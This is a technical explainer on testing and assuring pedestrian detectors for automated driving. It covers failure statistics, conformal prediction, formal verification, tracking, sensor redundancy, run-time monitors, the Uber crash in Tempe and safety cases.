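By day, the detectors missed women and men at similar rates. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men on average, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. The study doesn't establish why, but clothing, distance or location could all contribute. These figures may understate the problem, because annotators labelled sex for fewer people than age, and the detectors missed a smaller share of the people with a sex label, who were probably easier to see.

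For skin tone, the average difference was negligible, but three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. By contrast, *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and Nijssen, 2026) found that a YOLOv5 model trained to detect faces did notably worse on those of Black people. Leaving Black people out of the training data also increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. A face detector relies on facial detail, while a pedestrian detector can use the whole body, so neither result can substitute for the other. A carmaker has to measure the gap on its own detector, at its own cut-off and separately for day and night.

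Besides age, sex and skin tone, relevant differences include pose and occlusion, which matter for people who are bending, sitting or partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines these two factors. None of the safety scores above is broken down by group.

### Errors over time

Each pedestrian appears in many frames, so the timing of the misses matters as well as their number. The table shows three ways a detector can miss a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames at 30 frames per second. Detection delay is the time from when the pedestrian should be detectable to the first detection. Flicker is the number of switches between detected and missed.

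| Missed frames | Recall | Detection delay | Switches | Longest gap | Travel in the longest gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25 … 95 | 90% | 0 | 20 | 1 frame | 0.5 m |
| 41 to 50 | 90% | 0 | 2 | 10 frames | 4.6 m |
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 0.33 s | 1 | 10 frames | 4.6 m |

Once tracking software is following a person, it can usually bridge single missed frames. It may lose the person after a long gap, and a late first detection delays tracking. But repeated short misses can also delay a response. In the CARLA test, Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after it had been detected in four consecutive frames. A detector that missed every third frame would have 67% recall, but the planner would never receive the object under that rule.

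The class assigned to an object can also change from moment to moment. Volk and colleagues quote the preliminary US investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, whose software classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted different movements each time. A measure that ignores class would count all three as detections, so an evaluation needs to count class changes separately.

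Of the safety scores above, only the one by Volk and colleagues includes detection delay, measured from when an object enters the safety distance. The delay factor $f_t$ is 1 for an average delay of up to 0.1 seconds, then falls steadily to zero when the delay equals the car's braking time. Delays longer than the average count double, but early detections count as negative delays. If the detector finds a lorry two seconds early and a pedestrian one second late, the pedestrian's delay is doubled to two seconds, the two cancel out, and $f_t$ is 1. Gamerdinger and colleagues dropped the delay term from EPSM because it overlaps heavily with the collision term.

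Delay is easier to judge by the extra braking it requires. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly scores each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the system needs half a second to react after the first detection.

| Detection delay | Distance left for braking | Braking required |
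|---|---|---|
| none | 23.1 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 10 frames (0.33 s) | 18.4 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| 20 frames (0.67 s) | 13.8 m | 7.0 m/s² |
| 30 frames (1 s) | 9.2 m | 10.5 m/s² |

With braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the car can stop in time even if it detects the pedestrian about 20 frames late. On a wet road, with 4 m/s², it can't quite stop in time even if it detects the pedestrian at once. An average delay would hide the cases that exceed the limit, so a test should report the share of pedestrians that the system detects too late for the car to stop, separately for each speed and road condition.

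## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A car that detects all 100 pedestrians in a test early enough to stop might still detect as many as 3% of pedestrians too late. Showing that this share is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a failure. A million video frames of a few hundred people can't replace them, because a detector that succeeds or fails on one frame of a person tends to do the same on the others.

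### Frames and encounters

The sensible unit to count is the encounter, meaning one approach to one object, from the moment the system should detect it until the vehicle has passed or stopped. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more lead to a crash. A single missed frame does no harm in this example, so a test should count an encounter with all 14 misses in a row as one failure.

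The chance of such a run can be calculated from the miss rate per frame alone only if misses are independent. In that case, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss ten in a row with a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same dark coat against the same hedge. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which makes misses correlated over time.

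In a simple model, a detector has 95% recall per frame, and each miss is followed by another with probability $r$. The chance of ten misses in a row from a given frame onwards is then $0.05\,r^9$. Recall per frame is the same in every row below.

| Pattern of misses | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent frames ($r=0.05$) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Half of all misses followed by another ($r=0.5$) | 1 in 10,000 |
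| Nine in ten followed by another ($r=0.9$) | 1 in 52 |
| The same 5% of people missed in every frame | 1 in 20 |

Nobody seems to have published $r$ for a current YOLO model. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines misses that last a single frame, but indirect evidence suggests that many last longer. In the night-time track tests, two of the three cars hit the dummy in most runs, and many of the objects missed in *ContextShift* had no usable box at any score. A carmaker can measure $r$ on its own labelled video by counting how often one miss follows another.

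Clustering also makes a test smaller than it looks. With $N$ people, $m$ frames of each and a correlation $\rho$ between any two frames of the same person, the test is worth this many independent frames:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 people, 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames are worth about 1,980.

### The rule of three

If each encounter fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which a clean test would still have at least a 5% chance:

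$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 encounters. This is a modest target, because a fleet of 10,000 cars that each have one such encounter a day could still average one failure a day.

A single failure raises the amount of testing required by more than half. The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda=np$, so the bound after one failure solves $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.05$, which gives $\lambda=4.74$.

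| Failures in the test | Encounters for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

It can be worth planning a longer test that allows one failure. A detector that fails once in 100,000 encounters is ten times better than the claim, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A test of 47,000 encounters that allows one failure would wrongly reject it only 8% of the time. But the engineers have to choose between the two tests beforehand. If they stop at 30,000 when there are no failures and continue to 47,000 when there is one, a detector exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. And if they retrain the detector to fix the failure, they have to restart the count, because it is now a new detector.

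The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If snow makes up 1% of the 30,000 encounters, the test contains 300 snowy ones, and even with no failures among them, the failure rate in snow could still be 1 in 100. Making a separate claim for every combination of four kinds of weather, three light levels and three distance ranges requires 36 groups of 30,000 results, or 1.08 million in total. One approach from 100 m can supply a result for all three distance ranges, so this takes about 360,000 approaches. Being 95% confident in all 36 bounds at once requires about 66,000 results per group instead of 30,000.

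Encounters can be correlated too. A thousand passes by the same test dummy on the same road mostly measure how the detector handles that dummy on that road. The recordings should include many people, places, cameras and days, and the analysis should treat results from the same site as a cluster, as it does frames of the same person.

### Choosing the test cases

Few companies can record a million suitable encounters, so engineers also choose cases deliberately. One approach is to cover the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Five conditions (such as weather, light, road type, clothing and occlusion) with four values each give 1,024 combinations, but as few as 16 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values, such as fog with dark clothing. This can find gaps with few tests, but it gives almost no information about failure rates, because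 one success in a combination leaves an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate by the formula above.

Engineers can also search for failures. In a simulator, a program varies the sun's angle and a pedestrian's position and clothing, keeps the changes that lower the detector's score, and repeats. Manfredi and Wang's search for the worst one-pixel shift applied the same principle to real photographs. Searching finds weaknesses much faster than random driving, but 50 failures in 1,000 searched cases don't imply a failure rate of 5% on the road, because the program selected for failures. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. After engineers train the detector on the failures they found, they need new cases to test it.

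Importance sampling can turn a biased choice of cases into an estimate of the real rate. Engineers test rare, difficult conditions more often than they occur, then weight each result to compensate. If case $x_i$ has probability $f(x_i)$ on the road and $g(x_i)$ in the test, and $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

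Suppose fog at night makes up 1% of real encounters and the detector fails in 1 of 200 of them. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about 100 in night fog and probably zero or one failure among them. If half of the 10,000 encounters are in night fog instead, the test should produce about 25 failures there. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is 25 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 20,000.

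This estimate depends on the engineers correctly identifying which conditions are difficult. The other 5,000 encounters represent 99% of real driving, and with no failures among them, they give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,700, twelve times the estimate. A weakness that nobody expected, such as one triggered by reflective strips on clothing, could go undetected there. The estimate also depends on the weights. If night fog is twice as common as assumed, its contribution is twice as large.

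### Failures in simulation and in real images

Simulation makes it practical to test on large samples, but the results are useful only if the detector fails in the simulator where it would fail on the road. There is little direct evidence that it does. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) trained a detector on simulated images to find coloured cones, then tested it in a real laboratory and hallway and in simulated copies of both. The detector performed similarly in the two simulated places, but its performance differed more between the two real ones. Consistent performance across simulated scenes was therefore a poor sign of how consistent the detector would be in reality. The simulated images also matched the real ones less well in the more complex examples, which safety tests need most.

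The same problem appeared with bad weather, where monitors recognised synthetic fog much more easily than real fog. Both results are reasons to validate a simulator separately for each condition.

A supplier who relies on simulated tests should report how often the detector fails on the same approaches in simulation and in reality, as well as the average failure rate in each. Suppose engineers rebuild 200 recorded approaches in a simulator, and the detector fails in 20 of the recordings and 20 of the copies. If only two approaches fail in both, that is the overlap expected by chance, and the simulator is useless for predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss.

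### Conformal prediction

Testing measures how often a given detector fails. Conformal prediction starts from a tolerated error rate and enlarges the detector's boxes until they meet it. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to signals on French railways. Their simplest version works as follows:

1. Run the finished detector on labelled images that it hasn't trained on, and pair each detected signal with its predicted box.
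2. For each pair, calculate the margin in pixels that the predicted box would need on every side to cover the true box.
3. Sort the $n$ margins and pick the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate.
4. Add this margin to every box the detector predicts from then on.

With 99 pairs and a tolerated error rate of 10%, step 3 picks the 90th smallest margin. If a new signal comes from the same source as the 99, the margin it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. The argument needs no assumptions about the network, so it works for any detector.

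The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new signals. If a tenth of the signals appear at night, coverage could be 95% by day and only 45% at night. The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change, because the ranking argument fails. If the margins are calibrated only by day, signals at night will tend to need larger margins than the 99 calibration signals, so their places in the ranking are no longer equally likely. Consecutive video frames are also a problem because they can show the same signal repeatedly, so Andéol and colleagues took their 3,414 images at least five seconds apart.

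A more serious limitation is that this version covers only the signals the detector finds. The researchers therefore also tested guarantees for whole images, in which a missed signal counts as an error. The table shows how much the boxes had to grow for a tolerated error of 10%. A stretch of 2 means a box about twice as wide and tall.

| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, detected signals only | Stretch, all signals fully covered | Stretch, all signals, by area covered |
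|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| YOLOv5m, trained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, trained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |

YOLOv5m looks best in the third column because it outputs few boxes and places them well. When missed signals count as errors, its boxes have to grow until they cover the signals it missed elsewhere in the image. A box 20 pixels wide would grow to about 260, a fifth of the image width, and would no longer show which signal applies to the train. The pretrained YOLOv5m can't meet the target at any box size because it outputs no boxes in too many images.

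That study used a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.3. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the cut-off as well. Their method first lowers it until nearly every image has at least as many boxes as objects, then sets the margin around the boxes and the list of possible classes for each. At each step it picks the smallest adjustment $\lambda$ that satisfies:

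$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

$L_i$ is the error on calibration image $i$, from 0 to 1, and the extra term allows for the worst possible error on the next image. To calibrate the margins and classes, the actual method uses a cut-off chosen without the extra term. This cut-off is slightly stricter, so fewer boxes remain, and using it keeps the guarantee valid across the steps.

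On COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, the measured errors were at or very near their targets. With 10% error allowed for location and 10% for class, YOLOv8x kept 10 to 15 boxes per image, which had to be stretched by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8, depending on how strict the coverage measure was. DETR kept more boxes, 14 to 24, but they needed almost no stretching under the most lenient measure and a factor of 1.4 under the strictest. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so many of these boxes were surplus. The method does not limit false alarms, and a braking system could not act on every box.

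Stricter error targets can suddenly make the output useless. When Andéol and colleagues halved the total tolerated error for DETR to 10%, the average number of possible classes listed rose from 0.9 to 8.7 in the setting that balanced location and class. They also point out that guaranteeing the result for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

Conformal prediction also needs large samples. Because of the extra term in the formula, a tolerated error of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration images, even if the detector makes no errors on them. The rule of three requires 30,000 because it also guards against an error-free test result that was due to luck, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over lucky and unlucky calibration sets.

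### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a detector keeps finding an object under every change within a stated limit, such as altering each pixel's brightness by up to 1%. Testing can't prove this, because even a tiny image has more variants than anyone could try.

The basic technique passes ranges instead of numbers through the network. If a neuron computes $2x_1-x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the final score, and if the whole range is above the cut-off, no allowed change can hide the object. But the ranges grow too wide, because the calculation does not account for how values depend on each other. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for $x-x$, although the answer is always 0. Verification tools therefore split the problem into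 cases, such as a ReLU neuron being on or off. Thirty such neurons can produce a billion cases, so most of the ingenuity in designing these tools goes into avoiding splits.

Checking a box's position takes another step. *VerifIoU* (2024) converts ranges for the positions of a box's sides into a range for its IoU. If each side of a 28 × 72 pixel pedestrian box can move by at most two pixels, the lowest possible IoU is 24 × 68 / (28 × 72) = 0.81. The study tested the method on networks that find a single airport runway and left NMS and YOLO models for future work.

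*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results from the annual competition for verification tools. One benchmark used a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and an input of only 52 × 52 pixels. A tool had to prove that at least one box would still report the same object, with a score above a threshold, under any allowed change to the image. The table shows the best tool's results on this benchmark and three others, including one for VGG-16, an image classifier.

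| Network | Input numbers that can vary | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-down YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB YOLO | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The YOLOv2 result is progress, but the network is far from a detector that a car could use. An image 640 pixels square has about 150 times as many pixels as the network's 52-by-52 input. If the car's camera image were shrunk to 52 pixels wide, a pedestrian 25 m away would be less than four pixels tall. The proof also covers only the raw output before NMS and doesn't rule out false alarms.

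The Collins Aerospace network is closer to practical size, with 1.8 million parameters against 2.4 million for the nano YOLO26. But the tools only found counterexamples for it, which is much easier than proving that none exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the same counts for this network and CCTSDB YOLO. The number of parameters isn't the main obstacle, since VGG-16 has 138 million. How many inputs can vary, and by how much, matters at least as much.

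For a carmaker, these tools are therefore most promising on narrow questions. An overall change in brightness or contrast involves one or two numbers instead of a million, and the tools settled all 39 problems on CCTSDB YOLO, where only two numbers vary. A carmaker might be able to prove that no brightness change within 10% hides a given pedestrian before it can prove the same for arbitrary pixel changes.

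Verification tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from one high-ranking tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many tools use exact arithmetic as their model while a chip rounds every result. A proof for the 32-bit network doesn't carry over to its 8-bit version. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

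Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so the 66 successes don't show that the detector is robust for a pedestrian in a different pose. Engineers would still have to verify about 30,000 independently chosen images without a failure before they could claim that a detector is robust for 9,999 pedestrians in 10,000. At five minutes per problem, the average time limit for the cut-down YOLOv2, that would take at most 104 days on one machine, so the computing time would be manageable if the tools could handle full-sized detectors.

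## Tracking, redundancy and monitoring

Before a vehicle brakes, other software usually links the detector's boxes across frames, compares them with the output of other detectors or sensors, and decides whether the result justifies braking. This software can correct the detector's errors, but it can also make a small error worse and cause a crash.

### Tracking objects across frames

A tracker keeps a list of objects, each with a position and a velocity. For every new frame, it repeats four steps:

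1. Predict where each object should be now, given its velocity.
2. Match the predictions to the new detections, usually by overlap or distance. A detection without a match starts a new, unconfirmed object.
3. Update each matched object's position and velocity.
4. Delete objects that have had no match for too many frames.

The update moves the estimate part of the way from the predicted position $\hat x$ to the detected position $z$:

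$$x=\hat x+K(z-\hat x)$$

Suppose a pedestrian is 4.00 m to the left of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. At 30 frames per second, the predicted position in the next frame is 3.95 m. If the detector places the person at 3.85 m and $K$ is 0.3, the new estimate is $3.95 + 0.3 \times (3.85 - 3.95) = 3.92$ m. The classic method, a Kalman filter, calculates $K$ from the uncertainties of the prediction and the detection.

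If the detector then misses the pedestrian for ten frames, the tracker keeps moving its position estimate at 1.5 m/s. The estimate stays accurate if the person keeps walking, but is 0.5 m off if the person stopped when the gap began. Allowing longer gaps also keeps false objects on the tracker's list for longer. With a limit of 30 frames, a reflection that the tracker has accepted as an object stays on the list for a second after its last detection.

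Small objects are hard to match between frames. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the resized image shifts by about 8 pixels per frame, but a pedestrian 100 m away is only 3.3 pixels wide. The pedestrian's boxes in consecutive frames don't overlap, so the tracker has to correct for the car's turn before matching by overlap.

Trackers usually wait for several detections before they confirm a new object, which filters out brief false alarms but delays the response to real objects. If the detector finds an object in each frame with probability $p$, independently of other frames, the average wait for $k$ detections in a row is:

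$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}\ \text{frames}$$

The table compares the rule that Schreier and colleagues used, four detections in a row, with a rule that accepts any four.

| Recall per frame | Wait for four in a row (frames) | Travel at 50 km/h | Wait for any four (frames) | Travel at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.6 | 2.1 m | 4.2 | 1.9 m |
| 70% | 10.5 | 4.9 m | 5.7 | 2.6 m |
| 50% | 30 | 13.9 m | 8 | 3.7 m |

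The stricter rule adds little delay with a good detector, but it adds a second with one that detects the person in only half the frames. The looser rule confirms more false alarms.

### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that its software ignored her tracking history each time it changed her classification.

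| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
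| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Without a history of the pedestrian's past positions, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted, it assumed typical behaviour for that class, such as following the lane. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 m in three seconds, so her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever the label.

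The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. It needed about 39 m to stop from 72 km/h, assuming half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software allowed. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 22 m. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the delay ended, it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because its design didn't allow hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m, so instant full braking at 1.2 seconds might just have prevented the collision.

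The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real benefit could have been smaller.

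The recorded classifications came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the crash is evidence about perception systems in general, not about YOLO specifically. But a YOLO detector whose labels change from frame to frame could cause the same failure in a tracker that discards an object's history when its label changes. Uber later changed its software to keep the history and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision.

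### Several detectors and shared errors

A second detector helps only when it succeeds where the first one fails. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. But suppose that 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, perhaps because they wear dark clothes in fog, and that each detector misses half of them. Each then misses only about 0.5% of everyone else, and the share that both miss is:

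$$0.01\times0.5^2+0.99\times0.005^2\approx0.0025$$

That is one in 400, or 25 times the rate for independent misses. If both detectors miss the same people, the rate is one in 100, and the second detector finds no one the first missed. Engineers therefore have to count shared misses directly. In 10,000 encounters, the first detector should miss about 100 people. If the second also misses one of those 100, independence is plausible, but if it misses 25, multiplying the two rates badly underestimates how often both detectors miss the same person.

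Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give bounds for systems that combine several detectors or camera views, which they call versions. Voting can't correct an error that all versions share, and it keeps a result on which all versions are correct. The share correct in all versions is therefore a lower bound on the reliability of any voting scheme, and the share correct in at least one is an upper bound. (A method that averages boxes could escape the upper bound, because two loose boxes can average to one that fits.)

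The study tested seven detectors on 2,000 simulated images from CARLA. The last column of the table gives the mAP when the system keeps every box that any version produces. This reduces misses but also keeps every version's false alarms.

| Versions | Correct in all | Correct in at least one | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 80.6% | 52.2 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLO11n | 76.8% | 85.5% | 50.9 |
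| YOLOv8n, FCOS | 72.9% | 92.2% | 58.5 |
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n, YOLO11n | 73.3% | 86.9% | 48.7 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS, SSD | 64.1% | 94.7% | 55.6 |
| YOLOv8n on five cameras | 68.7% | 90.3% | 38.7 |

YOLOv8n and YOLO11n shared errors on 14.5% of objects, compared with about 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. YOLOv8n and FCOS shared errors on 7.8%, still more than twice the rate expected if errors were independent. Two versions of YOLO are therefore a poor choice for redundancy.

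The gap between the bounds is also a poor guide to what simple voting achieves. RetinaNet alone scored 58.8 mAP, more than any combination in the table. The study's best result was 60.9 mAP, from a vote among four detectors.

The upper bound is flawed as a safety measure because extra false alarms can raise it. Suppose two detectors both miss the same two of ten people and make no other errors, so the upper bound is 80%. If one then raises ten false alarms that the other doesn't, the bound rises to 90%, although both detectors still miss the same two people. For braking, it is better to count shared misses among real people and report false alarms separately.

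### Camera and lidar

Two detectors that use different sensors should share fewer errors than two that use the same image. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates.

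| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Even among objects at similar distances, the two sensors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They still complement each other, especially at close range. Within 10 m, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses 5.2% of objects, while one that requires both to agree misses 29.1%.

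Requiring lidar to confirm every camera detection would particularly hurt detection of small objects, which return few laser points. 13.7% of pedestrians and 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

The miss rates are high partly because the matching rule is strict. A detection counted only if its IoU with the true object, seen from above, was at least 0.3. For a pedestrian half a metre wide and deep, a position error of more than 27 cm in one direction counts as a miss, although a car could still brake for that detection. The study also doesn't separate results by weather or light. Darkness impairs a camera much more than a lidar, but dense fog impairs both, so a carmaker needs to measure shared misses in fog separately.

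### Monitors and their own errors

A run-time monitor works alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the detector seems unreliable. Confidence scores and filters for unfamiliar objects, such as the one in the SMIRK pedestrian-braking system, aren't enough on their own, because the detector may output no box for a pedestrian it misses.

Some monitors check the image instead. The monitor by Becker and colleagues measures how far the detector's internal features are from those of clean images, and adds 0.67 milliseconds to YOLOv10's runtime. At the first four levels of one darkening operation, its AUROC for telling the darkened images from the originals was 49% to 51%, which is close to chance, so it may give no warning as night falls. It also doesn't predict misses directly, and a detector can miss someone in a sharp image or work well on a blurred one.

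Other monitors learn from frames in which the detector missed something. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that looks for signs that a lidar detector has missed an object up to 50 m ahead. For comparison, they tested low confidence as the alarm, which did worse than guessing (AUROC 43.6%). Frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which probably raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

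| Monitor | Bad frames overlooked | False alarms on good frames |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, mildest degradation | 26–33% | 5% |
| Becker and colleagues, strongest degradation | 8–9% | 5% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, lenient setting | 50% | 24% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, medium setting | 20% | 50% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict setting | 5% | 76% |

At the strict setting, the lidar monitor is nearly useless as an alarm. About 15 of every 100 test frames contained a miss. The monitor flagged 14 or 15 of these and about 64 of the other 85, so an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4% of the unflagged frames contained a miss. Using four frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82% to 76%.

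Camera monitors have done better, though not consistently. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combined features from several backbone layers of DETR and Faster R-CNN. Their monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the driving images in which the detector had missed objects. In the 3% case, judging by its published F1 score, about 31% of its alarms were false.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests a monitor that compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects an image if the two disagree. At a setting that wrongly rejects 5% of good images, YOLOv8's recall for people rose from 64.3% on all COCO images to 84.5% on the accepted ones. The monitor only removes images in which YOLOv8 probably missed someone. It doesn't find the missed people, so the system still needs a safe response to the rejected images.

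The monitor helped less on unfamiliar images, where a warning matters most. It raised recall only from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, and from an average of 29.1% to 34.2% across six unusual kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% recall on such images in their conclusion, but their own results contradict this. Running DINO on every frame adds considerable computation, though they suggest checking only some frames of a video.

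### Slowing, stopping and handing over

A car can't brake hard at every alarm. At 30 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of good frames raises about 1.5 false alarms a second. Requiring alarms in several frames helps, but false alarms can cluster just as misses do, so engineers have to measure how often this multi-frame rule triggers on ordinary drives.

Slowing down is often the best first response. These monitors judge a whole frame and don't show where a missed object is, but a slower car needs less distance to stop for it. Suppose fog limits reliable detection to 40 m on a wet road. With half a second to react and braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from 58 km/h:

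$$16\times0.5+\frac{16^2}{2\times4}=40\ \text{m}$$

If slowing isn't enough, the system can perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and a drone needs somewhere to land.

A human operator needs time to take over. While the Uber car was moving, its operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone, and she looked up only about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking, and its alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help.

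Uber's system handled planned handovers better. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, the system warned the operator and began slowing the car if she didn't take over. The same approach could work for thickening fog or a gradually failing sensor, as long as the car can slow down safely without the driver's help.

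## Safety cases, standards and law

Before a carmaker can sell a detector with its tracker, monitor and fallback, it has to show that the combination is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a hazard, something the vehicle might do that could hurt someone. Engineers set a requirement for the vehicle that would prevent the hazard, work out what the detector must achieve for the vehicle to meet it, and collect evidence that the detector achieves it.

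### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a small YOLOv5 model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
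3. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes at full power.

The car brakes only if every step agrees, so each extra check can prevent false braking but can also cause a miss.

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's six stages, which cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the stages together require 34 documents.

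Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operational design domain very small. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

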